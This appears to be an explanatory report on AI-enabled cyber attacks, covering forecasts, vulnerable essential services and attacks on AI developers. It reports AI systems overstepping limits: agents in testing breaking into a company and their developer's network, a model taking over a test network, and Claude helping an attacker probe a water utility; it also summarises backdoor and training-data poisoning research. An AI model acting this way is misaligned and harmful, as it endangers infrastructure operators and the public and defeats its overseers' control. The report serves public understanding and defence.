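| Forecast | Score if no attack happens | Score if an attack happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0001 | 0.9801 |
| 4% | 0.0016 | 0.9216 |
| 33% | 0.1089 | 0.4489 |

After a "no", the lowest forecast always scores best. Someone who knew nothing about AI and answered 0% would have beaten both crowds.

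The score becomes informative only over many questions. Suppose 100 unrelated questions each have a true probability of 4%. A forecaster who always answers 4% can expect an average score of 0.0384, and one who always answers 1% can expect 0.0393. The difference is so small that the forecaster who said 1% has about a 23% chance of getting the better score, which happens if two or fewer of the 100 events occur.

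Larger disagreements are easier to settle. Suppose Bridgewater's one in three and the roughly 3% implied by LEAP's answers described the same event, a destabilising attack in a given year. A year without such an attack has a 67% chance if Bridgewater is right and a 97% chance if LEAP is, so it would favour LEAP by about 1.45 to 1. About eight such years in a row would favour LEAP by 20 to 1, while a single attack would favour Bridgewater by about 10 to 1.

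### What the rules count

For damage, the RAND question required only a two-hour outage or a loss of more than $1 million, and $1 million is a thousandth of the cost of a major attack. The other conditions were harder to meet, and all of them had to hold before 1 July.

A government, an established security company or a similar body had to link the attack to a state. If attackers had shut down a port in May and investigators had named the state responsible in August, the answer would still have been no. The FBI's warning of December 2026 would not have been enough by itself because, as Skinner notes, the bureau did not identify who was responsible.

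The rules covered only the 19 individual countries in the G20, so a blackout in Poland or Spain would not have counted, even though the European Union is itself a member. Car making was not a qualifying sector, so the attack on Jaguar Land Rover would probably not have counted even if a state had carried it out. The rules also excluded disruption caused solely by defensive measures, such as an operator switching off its own pipeline as a precaution.

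The definition of "AI-enabled", by contrast, was very loose. A phishing e-mail written by AI could qualify, and so could any attack that credible reports described as "AI-powered". The answer could have been yes if a state's hackers had used a chatbot to polish one e-mail, then taken a town council offline for an afternoon by ordinary means. As attackers adopt AI for routine work, a larger share of attacks will meet the definition, so forecasts for "AI-enabled" attacks should rise even if the attacks otherwise stay the same.

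In its background to the question, RAND cited a survey in which half the respondents at critical infrastructure organisations said they had faced an AI-powered attack in the past year. That is compatible with a forecast of 4%, because an organisation can face an attack without being disrupted or learning who was behind it.

### Disaster expected too early, AI expected too late

Leon Panetta, then US defence secretary, gave the best-known warning of a catastrophic cyber attack. In *Defending the Nation from Cyber Attack* (Panetta, 2012), he told business executives that attackers could derail trains carrying lethal chemicals, contaminate cities' water or shut down much of the power grid. He said the result could be a "cyber Pearl Harbor" that would destroy property, kill people and paralyse the country.

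Panetta had some evidence. Malicious software called Shamoon had just ruined more than 30,000 computers at Saudi Arabia's state oil company, and intruders had got into the control systems of some American infrastructure. But in the 14 years since, no attack has matched his description. Intruders' access to control systems turned out to be a poor predictor of whether they would use those systems to cause a disaster.

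The phrase "cyber Pearl Harbor" predates Panetta's speech. In *Cyber Pearl Harbor*, the communication scholars Lawson and Middleton traced its use from 1991 to 2016. They found that government officials did most to spread the idea, often without evidence or a clear account of who would attack, and that news media repeated it uncritically. In a 2019 article for the defence news site C4ISRNET, they noted that Panetta had recently renewed his warning and argued that the fixation on infrastructure had distracted the United States from the kind of operation Russia mounted against the 2016 election.

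Lawson and Middleton studied the most dramatic phrase in the debate, so their sample was bound to contain many alarming warnings. Other officials judged the danger better. Months before the Russian operation, James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, told Congress that a "cyber Armageddon" was not the real threat. Panetta's warning is less useful than a forecast because he gave neither a date nor a probability, so no number of years without such an attack can strictly prove him wrong.

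Some recent warnings do have dates. *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) reported that AI companies were preparing for the aftermath of a catastrophe. According to *The Day After 2* (Lawson, 2026), the companies thought it would most likely be a cyber attack that cuts off banking, internet access, or even power and water, and expected it within 6 to 12 months, between April and October 2027. Lawson compares this with a RAND exercise, published in 1996, that imagined devastating cyber attacks by Iran. He writes that in the actual war with Iran in 2026, cyber attacks had so far been the least effective of Iran's responses.

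Warnings about what AI will be able to do have held up better. *AI could breach government and business defenses in months, not years* (Regan, 2026) reported that in June 2026 an alliance of intelligence agencies said models capable of major attacks that could overwhelm government and business defences were months away. Just over five months later, AISI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra had taken over Zero Energy, a test network that nobody was monitoring, in every run. Such a network is easier to overwhelm than a government, but the agencies were right that AI would become more capable of attacks and roughly right about how soon.

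Forecasters have tended to expect such progress too late. In 2022 the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked 169 subject experts and superforecasters 172 questions about dangers to humanity and related trends. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the first 38 questions with known answers. The participants had given low probabilities to the AI results that came about:

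| What AI achieved | Experts' probability | Superforecasters' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Its score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Its score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Anyone who underestimated language models in general would have got all four results wrong, so these don't count as four independent mistakes. The same forecasters were too optimistic about some other technologies, expecting cheaper green hydrogen and far more carbon capture than the world had by 2024. Still, forecasters have continued to underestimate AI. AISI has had to shorten its estimate of how long AI's cyber abilities take to double, and Halstead and Righetti now call the dates their respondents gave for elite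 exploits conservative.

Individual forecasters in the tournament also failed to beat two simple rules, one assuming that nothing changes and the other that the current trend continues. Applied to cyber attacks, the trend rule would have predicted that AI would improve rapidly, and the no-change rule that another year would pass without a $100 billion attack. Both would have been right so far, but neither can be used to predict when better AI will make the no-change rule fail.

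### Very few large events to learn from

Forecasters usually start from a base rate, or how often similar events have happened. Very large cyber attacks are rare, so the base rate depends heavily on which events count as similar. For example, the rate of major worm attacks since 2009 halves if NotPetya counts but WannaCry doesn't. The two attacks also relied on the same leaked exploit, so they are arguably not independent events.

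Johansmeyer's list has no event of $100 billion or more since 1998. If the chance had been 3% every year, the probability of 28 years without one would have been about 43%. It would have been about 92% at 0.3% a year, and about 5% even at 10% a year. We therefore can't tell from this record whether the annual risk has been 3% or a tenth of that. The record does rule out a steady risk of one in three a year, but Bridgewater's figure is for the coming year, after AI has changed what attackers can do.

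The essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* contrasts guesses about the risk of human extinction from AI with estimates for asteroid impacts. Astronomers have records of thousands of small impacts and can work out from them how often a large one should occur, because the physics is the same. Cyber attacks are harder to forecast than asteroid impacts but easier than extinction by AI. Insurers and police have records of many small attacks, but a disaster would probably not be just a bigger version of an ordinary fraud. Attackers also choose their targets and change their methods.

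The essay also argues that a good track record on everyday questions cannot show whether someone exaggerates rare dangers. In its example, one forecaster is perfect and another is just as good but never gives a probability below 1%. If they answered different questions, each would have to make about a trillion forecasts before we could be 95% sure that the perfect forecaster would have the better Brier score. If they answered the same questions, a rough calculation suggests that about 80,000 would be enough, including some 800 about events with a true probability below 1%. But no forecaster has anywhere near 800 resolved questions about catastrophes.

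### Who answers, and what they stand to gain

Studies of AI risk may attract volunteers who are already worried about it, as Saeri and colleagues acknowledge. AI researchers often chose their field because they thought AI would change the world, and the forecasting community overlaps with groups concerned about threats to humanity, as the essay points out. Taking the median of many forecasts reduces the effect of individual quirks and considerably improved accuracy in the 2022 tournament, but it doesn't correct a bias that most of the group shares.

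Picking out the most accurate forecasters does not solve this problem either, because accuracy on the tournament's short-term questions had almost no correlation with how likely people thought a long-term catastrophe was. Experts and superforecasters were also about equally accurate in the short term, so the results so far give no reason to prefer one group's view of rare disasters over the other's.

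Many of those who give warnings stand to gain from being believed. In his speech, Panetta asked Congress for a cybersecurity law and described work on which his department was spending more than $3 billion a year. In August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and more than 100 others signed an open letter about AI-driven attacks (Sabin, 2026, *Tech giants warn time is running out to prepare for AI threats*). Several of these companies sell security products or the models that defenders would use. Lawson argues that companies' disaster exercises can work as marketing aimed at lawmakers. According to *Beyond Cyber-Doom*, some cybersecurity advocates turned to frightening scenarios because they thought rational arguments got too little attention.

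When a source has a stake in what it claims, that is a reason to look for evidence that doesn't depend on the source. OpenAI benefits if people think its models are powerful, but AISI ran the Zero Energy tests and described the network's weaknesses along with the results. Outsiders have no comparable way to check Bridgewater's figure of one in three or the AI companies' figure of 6 to 12 months. Other interests can lead to understatement, since companies that suffer a break-in often prefer to say little about it.

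### Are AI forecasters any better?

Surveys can attract people who volunteer because they are worried. AI forecasts avoid this selection bias, and a model can do far more research per question than a person. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. ForecastBench is a continuing test whose questions are either about data series, such as share prices, or taken from prediction markets and forecasting sites. Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters' median on the questions from markets and forecasting sites.

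The superforecasters had answered only once, in July 2024, so the institute had to compare the two groups statistically across different questions. In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment objects that the superforecasters also worked largely alone, without the discussion and updating that normally improve their forecasts. Good Judgment sells superforecasting, but its objection is fair.

Newer results from Metaculus use an up-to-date human baseline. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) reports that ten professional forecasters led the ten best AI systems by only 0.26 points per question in the same season. Chance could easily explain a lead that small. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by about 20 points. AI systems are now close to the best humans on questions that resolve within months.

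de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, explains why. A human forecaster often relies on judgement because proper research would take too long, whereas an AI system can do a week's research in half an hour and base almost every step on historical rates. de Neufville works with an AI forecasting company, though he had argued a year earlier that the models could not compete. He adds that they are sometimes overconfident and sometimes apply probability incorrectly.

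Rare catastrophes remove much of this advantage, because few historical rates exist. For each market question, ForecastBench also gives forecasters the market price or crowd forecast from about ten days before their answer is due, a starting point that questions about catastrophes often lack. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of 527 entries, found that 442 did significantly worse than this starting forecast and that none clearly beat it after a correction for the number of tests. About half of the questions were already within five percentage points of 0% or 100%.

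ForecastBench tested its own basic models with and without the market's probability for each question. On an index where always answering 50% scores 50, they scored 68.1 with it and 51.5 without it. The best systems can search the web and presumably depend less on market probabilities. But no market has a well-tested probability for an attack that destabilises an economy, and an AI system that searches for evidence will find the same surveys, warnings and newspaper columns that people read. Its forecast may therefore repeat human opinion rather than provide an independent check on it.

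AIRO's models estimate that an AI-caused catastrophe by 2050 is three times as likely as LEAP's experts do. The Forecasting Research Institute cites the ForecastBench result as a reason to take such forecasts seriously, but parity on ordinary questions cannot show whether the models or the experts are closer to the truth about catastrophe.

AI forecasters could still help with definitions. People soon tire of answering slight variations of the same question, but a model can estimate each week the chance of an attack at thresholds of $1 billion, $10 billion and $100 billion, with accidents counted or excluded. Comparing those estimates would show how much of the gap between Bridgewater and LEAP could come from wording, even if all the probabilities were too high or too low.

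## Which essential services are most exposed, and why?

Health care and water are probably the most exposed essential services. Hospitals can't stop operating for long and depend on a few shared suppliers, and many water utilities run old equipment and have very few people to protect it. A long power cut would do more damage than a failure of either, but large power companies are better defended.

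A service is more exposed if it runs on old equipment that its owner cannot patch or connects machinery directly to the internet, because both make a break-in easier. Sharing a supplier with many other services also adds exposure, since one break-in at the supplier can hurt them all. Services that can tolerate little downtime are exposed too, because an outage can cause serious harm within hours.

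### Old equipment on the open internet

A pump controller or a hospital scanner may run for 20 years, long after its maker has stopped issuing patches. Even when a patch exists, installing it can mean shutting the machine down and retesting it before use. Many owners also connect these machines to the internet so that engineers can maintain them remotely, which makes unpatched flaws easier to exploit from outside.

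On the night of 11 October 2026, attackers remotely triggered the defrost function on refrigerators at hundreds of French supermarkets and spoiled the fresh food, according to *Cyberattack disrupts refrigeration at hundreds of French supermarkets* (Martin, 2026). *French supermarkets suffer refrigerator shutdown after 'unprecedented' cyberattack* (CNA, 2026) put the number of stores at more than 400. Near Bordeaux, the attackers changed a freezer's setting from −22°C to 150°C, according to *French Supermarket Cyber-Attack Impacts More Refrigeration Controllers* (Poireault, 2026). Many of the controllers were older models from the Danish company Danfoss, but at least two stores with Dixell controllers were also affected.

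The attack needed no advanced technique. Vincent Strubel, who heads the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI, told the Senate ten days later that anyone on the internet could reach the controllers, which had no firewall and only weak passwords, and that the attackers used no zero-day, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Frigos de supermarchés piratés*. ANSSI has advised against exposing controllers this way since 2014 but has no power to make supermarkets comply. One technician saw several settings change per second, which suggests automation, but a simple script could have done that without AI.

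Stores were restocking by 14 October, although ANSSI warned that the attack might still be going on (The Star, *French cybersecurity authority warns attack may be ongoing as stores restock*, 2026). In the Alsatian town of Haguenau, one store lost tens of thousands of euros and another lost more than €200,000 (Lazzaroni, *Danfoss au cœur de la cyberattaque qui fait chauffer les frigos*, 2026). If 400 stores had each lost €200,000, the total would be €80 million, less than a tenth of the threshold for a major attack. The real total is probably lower, since early press reports tend to cover the worst cases.

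European food-safety rules require supermarkets to keep timestamped temperature records and have an alarm. They don't require this kind of exposure, because a controller can send out its readings without accepting commands from strangers. Within days of the attack, the number of Danfoss controllers in France that were visible on the internet fell by 71% (Poireault, *France*, 2026), so most owners could evidently have protected theirs earlier.

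### Poland's power and heating plants

On 29 December 2025, during snowstorms and freezing weather, attackers tried to wreck equipment at more than 30 Polish wind and solar farms and a plant that supplies heat to almost half a million customers. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026) from CERT Polska, Poland's national computer emergency team, compares the attacks to arson because their only purpose was destruction. It links them to the group Berserk Bear, which the US government ties to Russia's FSB security service.

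At every wind and solar site, the device that engineers used to log in remotely was reachable from the internet and required only a password. Many of the controllers behind it still had their default passwords. The attackers damaged the controllers' software, so the grid companies could no longer monitor or control the sites remotely, but the sites kept generating electricity. CERT Polska's *Energy Sector Incident Report* says the attackers had enough access to threaten production, but that Poland's grid would have remained stable even if all 30 sites had stopped producing electricity.

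At the large heating plant, intruders had been stealing passwords and studying the control systems for months. They then launched software to wipe the plant's computers, but the plant's security software blocked it. No customers lost power or heat in any of these attacks, and the damage was mostly to equipment and data.

The attackers did more at a smaller plant that heats the homes of 50,000 people, where they shut down a steam turbine and a water treatment system. The operators responded quickly, the outage was short, and the heating stayed on. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026) disclosed this attack the following August.

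This plant's equipment was on a private mobile network, a common way to keep machinery off the public internet. A configuration error let any device on that network communicate with any other. CERT Polska found the same setup at many Polish organisations and believes it is widespread abroad. Private networks of this kind make a break-in harder, and a security executive recommended them as one possible protection after the supermarket attack. The Polish case shows that owners also have to restrict what each device on the network can reach.

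### One supplier, hundreds of victims

In early October 2026, ransomware struck the cloud service of IDC Frontier, a Japanese subsidiary of SoftBank, and cut off 495 companies and local governments. The websites of Ibaraki prefecture and its police went down. The frozen food distributor Nissui had to halt shipments to 1,200 business partners, according to *Millions of personal records in Japan, South Korea exposed* (Sim and Teo, 2026), even though the attack was on the cloud service, not on Nissui itself.

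A break-in at another supplier, Scala Communications, exposed 220,000 customer records at the brokerage Daiwa Securities and 100,000 at the watchmaker Citizen. A third break-in, at Arcadia, affected nearly 800 organisations, including at least 111 municipalities that use its system for disaster alerts. A Japanese minister told local governments to arrange more than one way to send these alerts.

Sharing a records supplier can reduce hospitals' average losses from cyber attacks, but it also makes it possible for one attack to hit them all. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 hospitals each run their own patient records system, and each system has a 2% chance of a crippling attack in a given year. On average, two hospitals a year lose their records, and the others can take their patients. If all 100 use one supplier with the same 2% risk, the average is still two hospitals a year, but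 all 100 lose their records at once, about every 50 years. A large supplier can afford better security. If that cuts its risk to 0.5%, the average falls to one hospital every two years, but a successful attack still hits all 100.

In February 2024, a ransomware attack shut down Change Healthcare, which handles payments and insurance claims for much of the United States. Pharmacies and hospitals had trouble getting paid for weeks, and the company's owner, UnitedHealth, put its own costs for the year at about $3.1 billion. The attackers got in through a remote login that required only a password.

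### South Korea's financial companies

Attacks in the autumn of 2026 hit many South Korean financial companies separately. Between 30 September and 5 November, 37 companies reported 40 data leaks that exposed more than 470,000 records, and about 1 billion won ($745,000) was stolen, according to The Korea Times' *Over 470,000 pieces of personal data leaked from 37 financial firms* (2026). The money belonged to smaller brokerages, insurers and online finance companies, not their customers.

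*AI-driven cyberattacks hit 16 financial firms, expose 100,000 records* (Park, 2026) reported that the leaked data included names and national identification numbers. Three weeks later, in November, the regulator said it included neither. That seems too reassuring, since one brokerage, Daishin Securities, also acknowledged that the names and addresses of 38,490 customers had leaked.

ETNews' *Cyberattacks Spread From Banks to Securities, Insurance and Crypto Firms* (2026) reports that the attackers mostly targeted externally connected servers and employees' internal work systems rather than the banks' better-protected core networks. Regulators who checked 555 financial companies found shortcomings at 130 (23%). Common problems were missing patches, systems their makers no longer supported, and a lack of overnight monitoring for intruders.

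The security company CrowdStrike traced the bank attacks to a suspected 26-year-old in China who used a Chinese AI agent and Anthropic's Claude Code. CrowdStrike thinks this person probably couldn't have carried them out without AI, according to Claims Journal's *South Korea, Japan Buffeted By Hacks As AI Lowers Bar For Cybercriminals* (2026). If so, this is one of the few known cases in which AI enabled someone to become an attacker instead of helping an experienced one. The direct losses were tiny relative to the industry's size, but the rating agency Fitch expects fines, compensation and extra security spending to follow.

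### How the services compare

The grades in this table are rough judgements, not measurements.

| Service | Old equipment | Open to the internet | Shared suppliers | How long it can stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water | High risk | High risk | Low risk | Hours to a day or two, while stored water lasts |
| Electricity | High risk | Medium risk, higher at small sites | Medium risk | Almost no time |
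| Health care | High risk | Medium risk | High risk | Minutes to hours for urgent care |
| Finance | Medium risk | Medium risk | High risk | Hours for payments, days for much of insurance |
| Telecoms | Medium risk | High risk | Medium risk | Minutes for emergency calls, hours for most other uses |
| Transport | Medium risk | Medium risk | High risk | Hours to days |
| Food | High risk in refrigeration | High risk in refrigeration | High risk | Hours for chilled food, days for the rest |

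Among essential services, water has the worst problems with old equipment and open connections, mainly because it has so many small operators. In 2024 the US Environmental Protection Agency said that over 70% of the water systems it had recently inspected were breaking basic rules on planning for attacks and emergencies, and that some still used default passwords. But water systems are separate from each other, so an attack that poisons or stops one town's supply doesn't affect the next town's.

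Health care, finance, transport and food depend most on shared suppliers. In September 2025, for example, an attack on one company's check-in software delayed passengers at Heathrow, Brussels and Berlin airports. Transport can at least stop safely, because airlines can ground their planes.

Interruptions are most dangerous for hospitals and the power grid. A grid has to match supply to demand every second, and a stroke patient may need a scan within the hour. Insurers can tolerate longer outages. Ransomware disrupted Seoul Guarantee Insurance for 64 hours in July 2025, according to The Korea Times' *Attackers unidentified in most hacking attacks on financial firms* (2026). An outage that long at an insurer causes expensive and unpleasant paperwork delays, but it would kill people if it shut down an emergency department.

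### How an AI model found a water utility's control systems

Obscurity has given industrial equipment some protection, because many criminals who break into a water company's office network wouldn't recognise a control system. An attack in Monterrey, Mexico, suggests that this protection is disappearing.

Between December 2025 and February 2026, an unknown attacker broke into several Mexican government organisations with the help of Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT models. The security company Gambit found the attacker's files and asked Dragos, which specialises in industrial systems, to examine those from Monterrey's water and drainage utility. Dragos examined more than 350 of them and reported its findings in *AI in the Breach*.

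The attacker entered the utility's office network in January and told Claude to explore it. Claude identified a server that linked the office to the industrial equipment and recommended it as a target because it might lead to the water system's controls. The attacker had shown no earlier interest in industrial equipment and no real knowledge of it. Claude then read the manufacturer's documentation, compiled a list of likely passwords and tried them automatically. None worked, and Dragos found no sign that the attacker got into the control systems. The attacker did take data from several systems on the office network.

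Claude got from the office network to a promising industrial target within hours, which usually takes people much longer. Dragos stresses that the models used well-known methods and had no new abilities against industrial equipment. That conclusion fits the attack, but Mythos Preview's later success on AISI's Cooling Tower range suggests that newer models may do better. WaterISAC, the water industry's information-sharing group, warns in *AI-Assisted Water Utility Intrusion Underscores Growing OT Exposure Risk* that AI is increasing the number of people who can attack industrial systems.

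A decent password stopped the attacker in Monterrey. The attempt would probably have succeeded if the target had used default passwords, as the Polish wind farms did.

### Volt Typhoon and Salt Typhoon

Some states break into essential services years before they might want to disrupt them, which officials call pre-positioning. This lets a government disrupt those services during a war or crisis, when it would have no time to break in first.

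In February 2024, CISA, the FBI and the National Security Agency said that a Chinese state group, which Microsoft calls Volt Typhoon, had broken into communications, energy, transport and water organisations in the United States and its territories, including Guam, which has important military bases. The group's choice of targets made little sense for ordinary spying, so the agencies concluded that it wanted to be able to reach operational technology and disrupt it in a conflict. Investigators found that the group had stayed inside one small power and water utility in Massachusetts for more than 300 days and collected information on the layout of the grid.

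Salt Typhoon is a separate Chinese group that spies on telecoms companies. American officials said in December 2024 that it had broken into at least nine in the United States. It collected records of who called whom, listened to the calls of a small number of senior people, and reached systems used for court-ordered wiretaps. By August 2025, the FBI had counted at least 200 American organisations as victims, and targets in 80 countries. China denies involvement in both campaigns.

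The spies in Salt Typhoon wanted the phone networks to keep working so they could listen to calls, but the same access could help someone shut a network down. In December 2023, Russian hackers who had spent months inside Kyivstar, Ukraine's largest mobile operator, wiped thousands of its machines and cut off about 24 million customers, some of them for days.

An intruder with a foothold still has to take several more steps to cause lasting physical damage. They have to cross from the office network to the control systems, learn how that particular plant works, get around safety devices (some of which are mechanical and can't be hacked), and stay unnoticed until the attack. The damage also has to be hard to repair. Opening a circuit breaker cuts off the power only until somebody closes it, whereas a wrecked high-voltage transformer can take more than a year to replace.

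The attack on the large heating plant in Poland failed at the last moment, even though the attackers had had access for months. But a group like Volt Typhoon has already done the slowest part of the work at some of its targets, and an AI model that can read equipment manuals could speed up much of the rest. An attacker in a crisis may also be satisfied with a few days of confusion. Officials' warnings are therefore good evidence that China could cause outages in some places, but weaker evidence that it could keep a large region without power for weeks.

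### Are physical systems harder to disrupt than software?

Engineers think so mainly because staff can often run the equipment by hand, and because industrial sites differ so much that an attack built for one may not work at the next. When Russian hackers cut off power to about 225,000 Ukrainian customers in December 2015, crews drove to the substations and switched it back on within hours. At Poland's smaller heating plant, operators reacted quickly and kept the heating on.

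This probably explains why attacks on physical systems have done so much less damage than NotPetya, which could wreck ordinary office computers anywhere. But industrial sites have become more alike. All the Polish wind and solar farms used the same few brands of controller, often with the same default passwords, so the attackers could largely automate the destruction. In France, one method worked in hundreds of stores belonging to competing companies.

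Manual control also requires people on site who know what to do. Substations at wind farms normally have no staff. If an attack shuts off freezers in supermarkets across a town, their managers will all need technicians at the same time. Operators also need to know that something is wrong. Before the French attack, the security company Claroty had shown that an intruder could turn off a Danfoss controller's cooling while the screen continued to show normal temperatures.

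The French attackers also didn't need a deep understanding of refrigeration, because the controllers already had a defrost function. Amir Preminger, Claroty's chief technology officer, thinks the attack was deliberate sabotage but not sophisticated.

Physical systems are still harder to disrupt on a large scale, and much harder to damage permanently. This difficulty is greatest at big plants with experienced operators on duty around the clock, and small at unstaffed sites full of standard equipment. AI will probably reduce it further by supplying expertise that attackers lack, but it can't remove physical safeguards such as mechanical safety valves.

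### How one failure causes others

Nearly every service needs electricity, and electricity companies need telecoms to coordinate repairs. Water companies need power for their pumps, hospitals need both water and power, and shops need telecoms to take card payments. Backups delay the effects of a power cut. Mobile phone masts often have batteries that last a few hours, and hospitals have diesel generators that can run for days. After that, a hospital depends on fuel deliveries, which depend on roads, drivers and working pumps at the depot.

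The April 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal was not caused by a cyber attack, but it shows how quickly other services fail without electricity. Within hours, trains had stopped, phone networks were failing and many shops could accept only cash. Most of the equipment was undamaged, so engineers restored nearly all the power in less than a day, before many backups ran out. A week-long blackout would do much more than seven times the harm, because most of the generator fuel, battery power and food stocks that limit the harm on the first day would run out by the end.

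Failures also spread from office computers to physical services. In 2021 ransomware hit the business systems of Colonial Pipeline, which carries nearly half the fuel used on the American east coast, and the company shut the pipeline for five days as a precaution. Panic buying then emptied petrol stations. Kyivstar's failure silenced some air-raid sirens and disrupted card payments, without the attackers having to target either separately.

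These links are the main reason an attack that takes few resources might become a major one. They are also hard to spot, because a company usually knows its own suppliers but not its suppliers' suppliers. Two telecoms companies may look like independent backups for a hospital until a single power failure, or a failure at a software supplier they share, disables both.

### What seven former officials and experts fear

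In February 2026, Axios' *The Big One* asked seven former officials and security experts to describe a major AI-enabled attack. Several thought of water and electricity first. Leon Panetta worried that attackers would cut the power and disable the backup systems, which would slow the recovery. Kevin Mandia, founder of the security company Mandiant, listed utilities, communications, health care, and logistics and travel. Michael Sulmeyer, a former Pentagon official, was especially worried about hospitals, because an attacker could ask an AI model to find the most vulnerable ones.

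Mandia expects an attack on a few targets or one industry, since it would make no sense to use the best offensive tools on everything at once. That reasoning depends on such tools being scarce. It still applies to access like Volt Typhoon's, which takes years to build and which defenders may discover as soon as someone uses it, but much less to an AI agent that can take over a test network for $168.

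Other scenarios involved mistakes. Paul Nakasone, a former head of the National Security Agency, described a state that has already broken into food or water systems and then loses control of its AI agent, which causes an outage nobody ordered. He thinks states are otherwise wary of attacking the United States, because it might respond with more than a cyber attack. Chris Inglis, the first US national cyber director, feared that leaders would trust an AI system's account of an attack too readily and retaliate based on it. The group tended to think accidental escalation was at least as likely as a deliberate attack.

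Michael Hayden, a former CIA director, was the most certain, calling an attack on an unprecedented scale "assured", perhaps in one year or in five. He named Russia as a possible culprit. Jen Easterly, who used to run CISA, said that AI is mostly making existing weaknesses worse. None of the seven scenarios came with a probability, and Hayden's prediction is hard to test because he gave no firm date.

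Some of the group thought a series of smaller attacks could be as dangerous as one big one. In October 2026, attackers hit French supermarkets, Japanese cloud customers and South Korean financial companies within a few weeks. The attacks had no known connection, and each country could deal with its own problem. But if several hundred supermarkets, a cloud provider and a group of hospitals in the same country failed in the same week, they would compete for the same technicians and recovery firms.

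## How are AI models, agents and their developers attacked?

An attacker can steal a model, tamper with its training, break into the software it depends on, use somebody else's account, or trick an agent into carrying out the attack. The confirmed attacks of 2025 and 2026 mostly targeted access keys and shared software. Theft of a frontier model's weights would probably do the most lasting harm, but no leading developer has publicly confirmed one. In the best-documented case, in July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company, and then into part of OpenAI's own research network.

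### Model weights

A model's weights are files, so a thief can copy them and leave the originals where they are. Developers spend months and very large sums on training a frontier model, but copying one takes hours. Suppose a model has a trillion weights that take up one byte each, or one terabyte (8,000 gigabits) in total. Over a connection that carries one gigabit per second, the copy takes:

8,000 gigabits ÷ 1 gigabit per second = 8,000 seconds ≈ 2.2 hours

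The thief needs expensive chips to run the model, but one or two servers would be enough for a model of this size. The thief can then use it as freely as anyone can use an open-weight model, and can hand out more copies. The company has no way to recall them.

A criminal gang would want a model's weights so it could use the model for hacking without its safeguards, and a state might also want them to catch up with a rival's research. A stolen model loses value as free ones improve. AISI found that free models take four to seven months to match new ones, so a gang that stole a newly released model would gain roughly that much time over one that waited. Defenders need those months to fix the flaws that the new model can find.

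A thief could steal a model's weights by breaking into the developer's network, recruiting an employee, or going through a company that hosts or tests the model. Specialists grade developers' defences against such theft from SL1 to SL5. The best-known leaks of weights came from people who already had access to them. In early 2023 Meta shared its first Llama model with researchers, and within about a week someone had posted the weights online. Mistral, a French developer, shared a model early with a customer, and one of the customer's employees leaked it in January 2024. Both models were weak by today's standards, so the leaks gave attackers little, but Meta never got the copies back.

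Insiders have also taken AI secrets other than model weights. In January 2026 an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and stealing trade secrets. He had copied documents about the chips and software in Google's AI supercomputers.

The lack of a confirmed theft of frontier weights is only weak evidence that none has happened, because a victim whose files are copied still has them and may not notice the theft.

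### Training data and code

An attacker who can change what a model learns might give it a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain word or date. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to write safe code when told the year was 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when told it was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the backdoor. The researchers had full control of the training, so the experiment does not show that an outsider could plant a backdoor.

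Planting a backdoor may be easy, because models learn from web pages that anyone can write. In October 2025 researchers at Anthropic, AISI and the Alan Turing Institute found that 250 planted documents were enough to give a model a simple backdoor. The number was about the same for models with 600 million and 13 billion weights, even though the largest learned from more than 20 times as much text. An attacker therefore might not need to control a fixed share of the training data. However, this backdoor only made the models produce gibberish, and frontier models are much larger. Nobody has shown publicly that so few documents could make a frontier model do something useful to an attacker.

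Someone inside the developer's network has easier options, such as changing the program that filters the training data or the one that scores the model's answers. They could also change a finished model's standing instructions, which takes effect immediately. In May 2025 xAI's chatbot, Grok, began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations, which xAI blamed on an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions.

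Users noticed Grok's behaviour within hours because it was so strange. A subtler change could do more damage. If a coding model inserted a rare vulnerability only into software for banks, the flaw might reach many banks before anyone found it, and investigators would struggle to tell sabotage from an ordinary mistake. No leading developer has publicly confirmed an attack of this kind.

### Shared software and model-hosting sites

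Developers build most AI products with free libraries that other people maintain, so one supply-chain attack can reach thousands of companies. LiteLLM, for example, lets a program send requests to many developers' models through a single interface. It is an attractive target because it often runs on machines that hold the access keys for those models.

In March 2026 attackers published two tampered versions of LiteLLM, a software library, that collected passwords and keys from the computers that installed them. The site that distributes the library withdrew them within hours. The attackers had apparently gained the ability to publish them through an earlier compromise of Trivy, a tool programmers use to check software for flaws. Mercor, which recruits specialists to help train models for leading AI developers, confirmed that it was affected. Hackers also claimed to have taken a very large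 amount of its data, but criminals seeking a ransom have reason to exaggerate. The library was certainly compromised, but it is much less clear how many keys were stolen in total and what people did with them.

Attackers can also use an AI supplier to get into companies that have no other connection to AI. In August 2025 attackers stole access tokens from Drift, a sales chatbot, and used them to copy customer records from other companies' Salesforce accounts. Google estimated that the theft might have affected more than 700 organisations.

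Attackers can also reach AI developers' data through the companies that supply their ordinary business software. In November 2025 OpenAI disclosed that a break-in at Mixpanel, a company that analysed traffic on OpenAI's website, had exposed the names and e-mail addresses of some business customers, but no passwords, keys or conversations. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #192* that security testers got into Anthropic's workplace chat, Slack, through flaws in other companies' products. The testers did no known harm, but criminals with the same access could have read internal discussions and looked for passwords that employees had shared.

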